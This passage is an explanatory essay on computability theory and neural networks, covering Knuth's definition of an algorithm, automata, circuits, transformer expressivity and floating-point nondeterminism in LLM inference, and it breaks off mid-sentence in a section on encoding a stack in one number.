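# Is a trained neural network an algorithm? What computability theory says about neural networks and about understanding them

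## Algorithms, automata and neural networks: the terms needed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Programmers don't choose the weights by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are roughly what they want. The theory of computation is a branch of mathematics that took shape in the 1930s. It studies what step-by-step procedures can do and what kind of machine each one needs. Asking whether a trained network is an algorithm applies this theory to neural networks, and it combines three separate questions.

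The question of whether a trained neural network is an algorithm can mean several things. It can mean whether a person or a machine could execute the network mechanically, going from input to output by fixed instructions. It can also mean which of the standard machine models the network belongs with, which is largely a question about memory. But people who ask often want to know whether the network follows a procedure that a person could read. A *readable procedure* for a network is a description that is much shorter than its weights, that a person can follow, and that predicts its behaviour.

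Showing that a network can be executed mechanically does not show that it is readable. In the technical sense, a method is mechanical when whoever carries it out needs no understanding of it. A clerk with the weights and a very large supply of paper could in principle run the network with no idea what it was for.

### Algorithms

The usual reference for the definition of an algorithm is Donald Knuth's textbook, whose opening section appears in InformIT's *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth's running example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive integers m and n. The first step is to divide m by n and call the remainder r. If r is zero, the answer is n. Otherwise, n replaces m, r replaces n, and the division is repeated. For 119 and 544, the first round only swaps the numbers. The next remainders are 68, 51, 17 and 0, so the answer is 17.

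Knuth lists five features of an algorithm:

1. Finiteness: it always stops after a finite number of steps. Euclid's method does, because the remainder shrinks every round.
2. Definiteness: each step is unambiguous in every case that can arise. Nobody agrees on the remainder of −8 divided by −π, so Euclid's method has to guarantee that it only ever meets positive integers.
3. Input: zero or more quantities, taken from specified sets.
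4. Output: one or more quantities that stand in a specified relation to the inputs.
5. Effectiveness: someone with pencil and paper could do every operation exactly, in a finite time.

Effectiveness rules out arithmetic on arbitrary real numbers with infinite decimal expansions. Mathematical descriptions of neural networks usually use real numbers, but the computers that run the networks store each number in a limited number of bits (the network's *precision*).

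Knuth calls a procedure that has every feature of an algorithm except finiteness a computational method. His formal version consists of a set Q of states, with a subset I of inputs and a subset Ω of outputs, and a rule f that sends each state to a next state and leaves the members of Ω unchanged. The computation starts from an input x and applies f repeatedly. If the sequence of states reaches Ω, the first state it reaches there is the output. The computational method is an algorithm if the sequence reaches Ω for every x in I. This definition does not guarantee effectiveness, because f could be an operation nobody can perform, so Knuth then restricts the states to strings of symbols and f to simple pattern-matching on them.

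An algorithm that stops after finitely many steps can still take too long to be useful. Knuth gives the example of an algorithm that determines whether White can always win at chess, which would not finish within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Here, an algorithm is a finite set of definite instructions that a person or machine can carry out mechanically and that ends with an output, though some writers use the word more narrowly or more loosely.

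### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) modelled a person working out a number on paper. He replaced the person with a device that has finitely many conditions, now called states, and the paper with a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The device scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters. A finite table of these rules defines the machine. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. Because it never stops, it is a computational method in Knuth's sense, not an algorithm. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine as data on its tape and reproduces that machine's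 output. A computer that runs a neural network treats the weights in much the same way, as data for a general program.

Turing contended that these operations cover everything a person does in computing a number. Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent proposal using recursive functions. Their definitions look quite different but pick out the same set of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states the thesis as the claim that this set contains every function whose values a person could obtain by an effective method. Such a method has finitely many exact instructions, produces a result in finitely many steps, and requires no equipment but paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. The claim is a thesis and not a theorem because "no insight or ingenuity" has no formal definition. Some teaching notes, including Harvey Mudd College's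 *Turing Machines*, state a broader version of the 1936 thesis, which was about human clerks. In this version, any realistic model of general computation has the same power as a Turing machine.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns which functions have a mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* makes explicit that the thesis does not describe how any particular device arrives at their values. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives the example of a sealed box of gas with a heater as its input and a pressure gauge as its output. The gauge gives pressure as a function of temperature, P = nRT/V. A computer could calculate the same function, but the box runs no algorithm. So we can't infer anything about the steps inside a network from the fact that its input-output function is computable.

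### Three automata and the Chomsky hierarchy

To compare machines, theorists turn problems into formal languages. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings over one alphabet. A machine recognises a language if it correctly determines whether any given string belongs to it. For example, testing whether a number is prime becomes recognising the set of digit strings that represent primes.

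The machines differ in their memory, and Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, introduce them in that way. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads the string once, and the current state and current symbol determine the next state. Two states are enough to recognise the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s: begin in "even", switch state at every 1, ignore the 0s, and accept if the last state is "even". (The literature on networks calls this problem PARITY and usually asks for an odd number of 1s, which only changes which state accepts.)

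No finite automaton can tell whether brackets are balanced, as in (()()), for strings of every length. Suppose an automaton has N states. Among the N + 1 strings made of 0 to N opening brackets, at least two must leave it in the same state. It will then treat both alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. A *pushdown automaton* can solve the problem because it has an unbounded stack, of which it can read only the top item. It puts an item on the stack for every opening bracket and takes one off for every closing bracket. The string is balanced if the stack is empty at the end and was never already empty when a closing bracket arrived.

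A finite automaton with one stack cannot recognize the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which consists of strings with some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. It can use the stack to check the b's against the a's, but doing so uses up the stored a's and leaves nothing to check the c's against. This is only the intuition, but textbook proofs rule out every other way of using the stack. A *Turing machine* is a finite automaton with an unbounded tape that it can read and write anywhere. It can recognize the language by sweeping back and forth along the tape, crossing off one a, one b and one c each time.

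Noam Chomsky's ranking of formal languages, the Chomsky hierarchy, has a further level between the pushdown automaton and the Turing machine.

| Languages | Machine | Memory | An example the level above in this table lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Current state only | (Lowest level) Even number of 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | State and one stack | Balanced brackets |
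| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton | State and a tape as long as the input | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | State and an unbounded tape | Descriptions of programs that eventually halt |

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. In the context-free and context-sensitive rows, the machine may have several permitted moves at a step, and it accepts a string if some sequence of moves leads to acceptance. For a recursively enumerable language, the Turing machine must halt and accept every string in the language, but it may run forever on other strings. A machine that always halts with a yes or a no *decides* the language, which is a stronger property, and no machine decides the set of programs that halt.

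A finite automaton with one stack is a pushdown automaton, and adding a second stack makes it as powerful as a Turing machine. To simulate a Turing machine, the automaton tracks the machine's state in its own states and stores the written part of the tape on the two stacks. The left stack holds the symbols to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the scanned symbol, with everything to its right beneath it. An empty stack stands for blank tape. To move the head right, the automaton removes the scanned symbol from the right stack and puts the symbol the machine writes on the left stack. To move left, it replaces the scanned symbol with the new one, then moves the top symbol of the left stack onto the right stack. With only one stack, an automaton can reach a buried symbol only by discarding those above it, whereas a second stack can store them. A third stack adds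 no power, because a Turing machine can already keep any number of stacks on its tape.

### Circuits

Automata read a string one symbol at a time, whereas Boolean circuits take in the whole string at once, which makes them more like most neural networks. A circuit is a loop-free diagram of gates connected by wires. It takes n input bits, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and one gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is the total number of input bits and gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input bit to the output gate.

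A circuit with n input wires takes exactly n bits, so recognising a language with strings of every length requires a *circuit family*, with a separate circuit for each n. A family is an infinite list, and there may be no finite set of instructions that produces it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), shows that families of tiny circuits can recognise even some languages that no Turing machine can decide. If a language's strings consist only of 1s, there is just one string of each length to judge, so the circuit for that length can have the right answer built in. Theorists therefore often add a *uniformity* condition, which requires that some Turing machine with very limited resources can produce the description of the nth circuit from n.

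Circuit theory mostly measures how a circuit's size and depth grow with n, the number of input bits. In the lecture slides *Neural computation models* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Hsu explains why small circuits cannot compute every function. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ yes-or-no functions of n bits, already more than four billion for n = 5, but far fewer circuits of modest size. The circuit class that comes up most with transformers is TC0, in which depth is fixed, size can grow polynomially with n, and majority-vote gates are allowed alongside the usual ones.

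This ranking orders problems differently from Chomsky's, so it makes little sense to ask how powerful a network is without saying which ranking is meant. A shallow circuit with a majority gate can easily decide whether more than half of a string's bits are 1s, but a finite automaton cannot, because it would need to keep an unbounded count. Conversely, a finite automaton can easily track a long series of shuffles of five objects and report whether they end up in their original order. Strobl and colleagues note that this problem lies outside TC0 if a widely believed but unproved assumption holds.

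### Networks

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function such as R(z) = max(0, z). For two bits x and y, the unit R(x + y − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate. A *feedforward network* arranges units in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A *forward pass* runs the numbers through the network once, from input to output, with the weights held fixed.

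Like a circuit, a plain feedforward network takes inputs of one size. A *recurrent network* takes a string of any length, because it applies the same weights again at every symbol and carries a list of numbers forward from one symbol to the next. The even-1s language gives a small example. Carry a single number h, starting at 0, and on reading the bit x replace it with

R(h + x) − 2R(h + x − 1).

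The result is 0 if h and x are both 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1. So h flips whenever x is 1, like the state of the two-state automaton, and ends at 0 when the number of 1s is even.

A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position. In every layer, a step called attention scores the other positions for relevance to the current one, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the information at those positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the text.

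A transformer generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token, using only the tokens so far. A separate output rule picks one, either the most likely token or a random draw. That token is added to the text and the network runs again, until the rule picks a special end token. The output therefore depends on more than the weights. A network is *fully specified* if its architecture, weights, number format, order of operations, output rule and any random seed are all fixed.

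Next-token probabilities do not guarantee that the text ever ends. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, give a toy model that generates a sequence of coin tosses. If the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads too and the sequence never ends. If it is tails, each further step is either another tails or the end, with equal chances. The model therefore assigns half of its probability to an infinite sequence.

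### Expressivity, learnability and unbounded inputs

The weights in the formula for counting 1s were chosen by hand. The formula proves something about *expressivity*, which is what an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. It is no evidence either way about *learnability*, which is whether training on a finite set of examples would find those weights, or others that work equally well on longer strings. Strobl and colleagues treat expressivity as a prerequisite for learning, which seems right, because training cannot find weights that recognise a language if no such weights exist. But suitable weights can exist without training being able to find them. Fitch and Friederici observe that surprisingly simple recurrent networks match Turing machines in principle, but that getting such networks to do some of the tasks a Turing machine can do has been difficult or impossible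 in practice.

The levels of the Chomsky hierarchy differ only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Any limit on input length makes every language finite, and every finite language is regular, because a finite automaton can have a separate path of states for each string. Fitch and Friederici concede that proofs resting on infinity are, strictly, irrelevant to finite brains with finite time, and the same is true for finite computers.

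The classes are still useful when inputs are bounded, because they help show how short a description can be and whether it still works on longer inputs. For example, a finite automaton could check whether the brackets match in strings of at most 100 round and square brackets. It would have to be in a different state after each possible run of up to 50 opening brackets, since each run needs its own sequence of closing brackets. It would therefore need at least 2⁵¹ − 1 states, or about two quadrillion. A pushdown automaton can do the same job with a handful of rules, and the same rules work for longer strings.

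Theorems about neural networks therefore depend heavily on their idealisations. A *fixed system* is one network whose weights, precision and *context window* (the stretch of text a transformer can read when it produces the next token) do not change, run under one fixed rule for feeding it text. A *scaling family* is a series of networks in which the precision, the window or the size grows with the length of the input, much as a circuit family has a new circuit for each length. A theorem about a scaling family, or about a single network with unlimited numerical precision, does not automatically hold for a fixed system.

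## The argument that a fully specified network is an algorithm

The case for calling a trained network an algorithm needs no theorem about neural networks. It only compares what a computer does when it runs one with Knuth's conditions of finiteness, definiteness, input, output and effectiveness. The premises are:

1. A fully specified network has finitely many weights, each a number of finite length, and its architecture has a finite description.
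2. Every operation on those numbers is definite, and a person with pencil and paper could do it exactly.
3. The architecture and the length of the input settle in advance how many operations a forward pass takes, so the pass always stops.
4. The pass takes its input from a specified set and delivers an output that stands in a specified relation to it.
5. Any procedure that meets these conditions is an algorithm.

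It follows that a forward pass through a fully specified network is an algorithm. Strictly, the algorithm is the weights together with the rules for using them, since the weights alone contain no instructions. Brette denies that the brain runs algorithms but accepts that artificial networks do, because his criterion is whether a system's activity divides into discrete steps, and the activity of artificial networks does.

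### A network small enough to run by hand

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits, x and y, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Three threshold units can compute it. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its total is above 0, and otherwise outputs 0. The totals are:

- Unit A: x + y − 0.5
- Unit B: x + y − 1.5
- Unit C: A − B − 0.5

The network consists of six weights (five are 1 and one is −1), three biases and the wiring. Unit A computes OR, unit B computes AND, and unit C gives the answer.

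| x | y | Total at A | A | Total at B | B | Total at C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

For each unit, a clerk does two multiplications, two additions and one comparison. The three units take fifteen operations in total for any input, and the clerk doesn't need to know what XOR is.

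A language model's forward pass consists of much the same kinds of step, but far more of them. A common rule of thumb counts two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, drawing on earlier work on how models improve with size). A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token therefore needs about 2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At one operation a second, with no breaks, the clerk would spend about 4,400 years on each token.

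That is a slight underestimate, because the rule leaves out the arithmetic attention uses to compare positions with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Cankaya also cites averages from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, of about 5,400 tokens for a prompt and 600 for a response. The clerk would need about 27 million years for one such exchange. This doesn't contradict the premises, since Knuth's finiteness condition allows any finite number of steps. But "a person could carry it out" is true here only if we ignore how long it would take.

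### Weights with infinitely many digits

Textbooks usually treat weights as real numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits that no rule generates. The first premise is false for a network with such weights, and the network can do things that no algorithm can.

*Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) describes a recurrent network of this kind, which Siegelmann developed with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units' values and the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that turns anything below 0 into 0, turns anything above 1 into 1, and leaves values in between unchanged. The network has finitely many units, and its weights never change.

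A single weight in such a network can hold an infinite table. Any infinite sequence of bits can be written as a number w between 0 and 1 in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The network computes σ(4w − 2), which equals the first bit, b, because w is at least 3/4 when b is 1 and at most 1/2 when b is 0. It then replaces its working copy of w with 4w − 2b − 1, which deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place. After n rounds it has the nth bit. If the nth bit records whether the nth computer program eventually halts, the network answers that question correctly for every n, which no Turing machine can do.

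Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with real weights compute, in polynomial time, exactly the functions in P/poly. These are the functions a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time if it receives a string of advice along with each input. The advice may depend only on the input's length, and its own length may grow only polynomially, but it need not be computable. Circuit families of polynomial size compute the same class if there is no uniformity condition. With rational weights, the networks have the same power as Turing machines.

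Siegelmann considers the objection that nobody can build a system with infinitely precise constants. She first replies that nature does not depend on our measurements, since the planets move according to the exact value of the gravitational constant whether or not anyone knows it. Her second reply is a theorem that "linear precision suffices", meaning that the first q steps of a run depend only on a number of bits proportional to q. A network with finite-precision weights could therefore reproduce any one finite run. But longer runs need more digits, and no finite set of instructions can generate all the digits of an uncomputable weight. A physical network would also face noise, and Siegelmann notes that some kinds of continuous noise can reduce what these networks recognize to the regular languages, or even to languages in which only the last few symbols of a string matter.

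A more radical reply is to widen the notion of an algorithm. In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan argue that what is computable always depends on the basic operations a machine can perform, and that Turing's choice of operations has no special status. They describe an imaginary device that stores real numbers as amounts of charge and adds them exactly, which no Turing machine can do for arbitrary reals. In their broader sense of the word, a network with real weights could run an algorithm too. But they agree that Turing correctly identified what an unaided human clerk can compute. Knuth's effectiveness condition is about a human with pencil and paper, and nobody could give that person an uncomputable weight to work with.

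Deployed networks have finite descriptions. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

A computation can still use a weight with infinitely many digits if a program can generate them. For example, a short program can produce as many digits of π as anyone wants, so a clerk could work with a weight of π to any desired accuracy. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, study networks whose weights are computable in this sense. They count a function on the real numbers as computable if some Turing machine can turn ever closer approximations of the input into ever closer approximations of the output. They use "algorithm" for such functions, although the machine may never reach an exact answer. By this standard, a feedforward network with computable weights and a computable activation function is computable.

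Boche and colleagues prove limits on two things people want from networks, classification and training. Every function that is computable in their sense is continuous, but a classifier's output jumps from one class to another. Unit A of the XOR network is an example if x and y can be any real numbers. When x + y is exactly 0.5, no finite number of digits is enough to tell whether the total is above 0 or equal to it. On a connected domain, such as all the points inside a square, a computable classifier must put every point in the same class. For any training method and any size of data set, there is also a network with computable weights whose exact function the method cannot recover from any data set of that size.

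Both limits largely disappear once programmers quantise the numbers, making every value a multiple of some fixed unit. Comparisons are then exact. Boche and colleagues show that, for a given architecture, one procedure can recover the exact function of any network with integer weights from a suitable data set. But if the original real-valued function is not computable, no algorithm can determine in general where the quantised version is close to it. A quantised network can therefore be an algorithm even if no one has a guarantee that it solves the problem its makers intended.

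### The order of additions

Finite-precision numbers support the first premise but complicate the second, because computers round after almost every operation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on why large language models (LLMs) give varying outputs, illustrates this with numbers limited to three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

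"Multiply the inputs by the weights and add the products" is therefore not a definite instruction until someone fixes the order of addition. The order doesn't matter for the XOR network, because binary can represent its halves and whole numbers exactly. A unit in a large model may add thousands of products, and the routines that do this on graphics processors (GPUs) use whatever order suits the hardware.

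These tiny differences can have large effects. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The output rule always picked the most likely token, so there was no random sampling. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary on that test and varied by less than half a percentage point on two others.

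Yuan and colleagues trace the variation to near-ties between tokens. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so two long chains of reasoning can end in different answers.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads, which would make it vary unpredictably from run to run. Thinking Machines finds this explanation incomplete. The company repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. It says a forward pass always adds in the same order for a given batch size, but the batch size varies with how busy the server is. A user can't see the other requests, so the output seems to change for no reason.

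Cankaya's experiments favour the second explanation. When the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work all stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical bits. The only real exception came from certain routines for unpacking compressed weights. These routines use atomic additions, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so a network that runs on one is not definite in Knuth's sense.

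Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of several NVIDIA GPUs. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with 4,000 tokens of text, none of 71 million intermediate values differed from the GPU's. This is the best evidence for the second premise, because a different machine followed the same written rules and arrived at the same bits, which is what the argument expects of the clerk. To make such a reconstruction possible, an operator has to record five things:

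- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format in which they run
- how the GPUs share the work
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass

The alternative is to write routines whose results do not depend on such circumstances. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents routines that produce identical bits however many GPUs share the work. But making results independent of one condition does not make them independent of others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducible modes of two production programs for serving language models, varying, among other things, the batch, how the program split the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. For one of the two models they tried, every version of these modes produced some mismatches.

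Qin and colleagues then built their own system, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that such variations cannot change the output. The proof assumes that some components, including the compiler, work correctly, but the system also passed all 5,488 of their test comparisons. Their formal definition of the goal holds constant the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects values. Any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random sampler must then produce identical bits at every position that both reach.

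The second premise holds for a fully specified network, but a file of weights does not fully specify one. The file and the usual formulas together determine a family of very similar algorithms that add numbers in different orders. On a typical commercial service, the algorithm that handles a given request depends partly on how many other people are using the service.

### Random draws

The apparent indefiniteness of choosing a token at random is easier to resolve, because computers normally compute "random" numbers by fixed arithmetic from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce every draw. In Vosti, Qin and colleagues therefore treat sampling as a deterministic function of the network's raw scores for the possible tokens and the sampler's current state.

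If a service takes its random numbers from a physical source instead, one can treat those numbers as another input. A clerk with a written list of them would have no choices to make.

Randomness could in principle restore some of the power of real weights. Siegelmann reports that networks with rational weights can compute more than Turing machines can if they can toss a coin whose probability of heads is an arbitrary real number. Samplers on ordinary computers can't provide such a coin because they store probabilities in finitely many bits.

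### Generation that never ends

The third premise is about a single forward pass, but a language model writes a reply by running one pass after another until the output rule picks the end token. It may never pick that token, as the toy model of coin tosses showed. A model that always picks the most likely token can also get stuck if, after many repetitions of a word, that word is still the most likely to come next. In Knuth's terms, the generation loop is a computational method but may not be an algorithm. It resembles Copeland and Sylvan's example of a Turing machine that prints the digits of π, which produces each digit in a finite time but never finishes. The definition in *Vosti* allows for this, since it requires two runs to agree up to the point both have reached but does not require either to finish.

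In practice, operators limit the number of tokens a model can generate. Yuan and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens for their reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. If the specification includes such a limit, the loop runs a bounded number of forward passes, each of which stops, so the third premise also holds for the whole reply.

An open-ended conversation is different because the user keeps adding text. Copeland and Sylvan discuss machines that receive new symbols while they run, such as a cash machine that serves one customer after another. An ordinary Turing machine can reproduce such a machine's work from a complete list of its inputs if the machine eventually halts, but may not be able to if it never halts. Each reply of limited length can be the output of an algorithm even if the conversation as a whole is not.

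### Whether anyone has specified the output

The fourth premise has a weak reading and a strong one. We can describe the output of Euclid's method without mentioning the method, as the greatest common divisor of the inputs. We can do the same for the XOR network, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Nobody has such a description for a language model. "A sensible continuation of the text" is too vague, and the network doesn't always produce one. We can state the relation between its input and output exactly only by saying that the output is whatever the network's operations produce.

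The weak reading is enough for Knuth's formal definition of a computational method, whose rule f can be any effective rule, whether or not anyone has a separate account of what it computes. On this reading the premise is true. A reader who thinks an algorithm must be a method *for* something will want the strong reading, and on that reading the argument fails for most large networks. Determinism doesn't help, because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce outputs that differ from the intended ones.

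### Objections to the word "algorithm"

The fifth premise treats a textbook list of conditions as a complete definition of an algorithm, but logicians have not settled whether a complete definition exists. In *What is an algorithm?*, Gurevich (2011) asks whether the notion can be rigorously defined in full generality, and what kind of thing an algorithm is.

One common answer is that an algorithm is more abstract than a program. Two programmers can write Euclid's method in different languages, and most people would say they have written the same algorithm. That suggests defining an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no suitable equivalence relation exists. For example, if one program finds remainders by division and another by repeated subtraction, whether they run the same algorithm seems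 to depend on whether we count division as a single step.

The same question arises for the XOR network. Swapping units A and B, along with their weights, changes the list of numbers but surely not the algorithm. Another network computes XOR using the totals x − y − 0.5 and y − x − 0.5 for its first two units, and the sum of their outputs minus 0.5 for its third. It checks for "x without y" and "y without x", which many people would call a different algorithm. It is unclear whether two runs of a language model that differ only in the order of their additions use the same algorithm. They are distinct as programs, but hardly anyone would describe them as two methods.

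The logician Yiannis Moschovakis claimed that no state machine describes the sorting method mergesort at its natural level of abstraction. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. This description leaves out which half to sort first and where to keep the other half in the meantime, but anyone specifying a conventional machine has to decide both. In *Algorithms vs. Machines*, Blass and Gurevich (2002) replied with a natural description of mergesort as a recursive abstract state machine, a model whose steps can be as coarse as its author likes.

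Both sides of that dispute want a description at the algorithm's level of detail. Someone who thinks of algorithms this way could accept all the facts about the clerk and still say that the network is only a program. It may implement an algorithm, such as adding column by column and carrying the tens, or it may not implement any that we would recognise. The argument from Knuth's conditions is not enough to settle this, and we would have to examine the particular network to find out.

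In machine learning, "algorithm" often means the training method rather than the trained network, which practitioners usually call a model. Boche and colleagues, for example, define a learning algorithm as a computable function that takes a set of examples and returns the weights. The two usages are compatible. Training is a procedure whose output, together with the rules for running it, is another procedure, just as a compiler is an algorithm that outputs programs. But the usages are easy to confuse. A researcher who claims to understand the algorithm may mean the training code, which can be short and clear even if nobody can follow the network it produces.

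A more damaging objection is that the standard for being an algorithm is too easy to meet. Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of integers is computable, because a program can store every input with its answer. By this standard, the four rows of the XOR table are enough for an algorithm, and so is a table that someone filled in by rolling dice. Every function with finitely many possible inputs qualifies, so qualifying does not set a network with a limited input apart from any other such function.

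The network is much smaller than the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list, whereas the weights fit on a single disk. But brevity is not one of Knuth's conditions, and 140 gigabytes is still long for a human reader.

Some things don't count as algorithms under this argument. Brette's example is a tent, which responds to a push in a way that physics can describe exactly, but without any sequence of steps. Networks with uncomputable weights don't qualify either, nor does a file of weights alone. A fully specified network, run for one pass or up to a fixed length, is an algorithm in the procedural sense because it is a finite set of definite instructions that a clerk could follow to an output without understanding them. This was already true of the network before training, when its weights were random.

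## Proofs about feedforward and recurrent networks

Any fully specified network counts as an algorithm, whatever its architecture, but theorems about expressivity do distinguish between architectures. The most famous of these theorems is about feedforward networks, and people often take it to mean that neural networks can compute anything.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem is about continuous functions on a bounded region, such as all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm give the classical version in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*. For any such function and any error ε greater than 0, some network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. The activation function can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial, such as R(z)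 = max(0, z).

With a single input it is easy to see why. This network approximates x² between 0 and 1:

0.2R(x) + 0.4R(x − 0.2) + 0.4R(x − 0.4) + 0.4R(x − 0.6) + 0.4R(x − 0.8)

It matches x² exactly at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and runs in straight lines between those points, because each unit after the first adds one bend. The largest error is 0.01. With N evenly spaced units, the largest error is 1/(4N²), so reducing it to 0.0001 takes 50 units. Functions of many variables can need far more, and Hsu warns that the number of hidden units might be large.

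A class of machines is *Turing-complete* if it contains, for every computable function, a machine that computes it. The approximation theorem doesn't show that feedforward networks are Turing-complete. A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs, whereas a Turing machine takes strings of any length. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy outside the region. For example, the network above gives 17.2 instead of 100 at x = 10. Reducing the error further may require a new network, but one Turing machine can compute x² to any requested number of digits.

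The theorem also covers some functions that no algorithm can compute. One example is a constant function whose value is an uncomputable number, such as one whose digits record which programs halt. For every ε, some network comes within ε of this function, since a single bias close enough to the number is sufficient. But no single algorithm can produce such a network for every ε.

Bournez and colleagues connect approximation with computation. They construct one fixed network, at most 12 units wide, that can approximate every function made of linear pieces with rational coefficients. Its inputs are a point x, an encoded description of a function f, and the permitted error. The network's output becomes its next input, and after enough rounds the result is within the permitted error of f(x). The number of rounds depends on how long f takes to compute. A further theorem extends this to every continuous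 function. The description of f has the same role as the table of another machine given to Turing's universal machine. The network's ability to approximate all these functions comes from the feedback, which a plain feedforward network lacks.

### Threshold units with loops

The study of networks with feedback began with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts (1943), who modelled a nerve cell as a threshold unit that either fires or does not. When these units are connected in a loop, a unit's firing can affect whether it fires later. Stephen Kleene (1956) proved that these networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

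Half of the proof is simple counting. A network of N threshold units has 2ᴺ possible patterns of 0s and 1s. The current pattern and the next input symbol determine the next pattern, so the network is a finite automaton with at most 2ᴺ states.

The other half requires a network for every finite automaton. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (recurrent neural networks), Korsky and Berwick (2019) construct one with a unit for each pair of a symbol x and a state q. The unit should be 1 exactly when the network has just read x and the automaton is now in q. It has a bias of −1, and it receives a signal of 1 if the current symbol is x and another signal of 1 if the previous state was one from which x leads to q. Its total is 1 if both signals arrive, and otherwise at most 0, which R turns into 0.

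The automaton that checks for an even number of 1s needs four units. Suppose it is in the state "even" and the next symbol is 1. The unit for "just read 1, now odd" gets 1 from the input, 1 from whichever unit stood for "even", and −1 from its bias, so its total is 1 and it becomes 1. The totals at the other three units are 0 or −1, so they become 0.

Siegelmann (1996) proved that a recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton if its activation function approaches different limits as its input goes to minus infinity and to plus infinity. The usual S-shaped curves meet this condition, so sharp thresholds are not essential.

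### A stack in one number

A threshold unit holds one bit, but a unit that can take any rational value between 0 and 1 can hold a string of bits of any length. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) used such units to simulate a Turing machine with a network of fixed size. As in the network with real weights, the activation function σ keeps each unit's value between 0 and 1.

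The network stores a stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with b₁ on top, as the number

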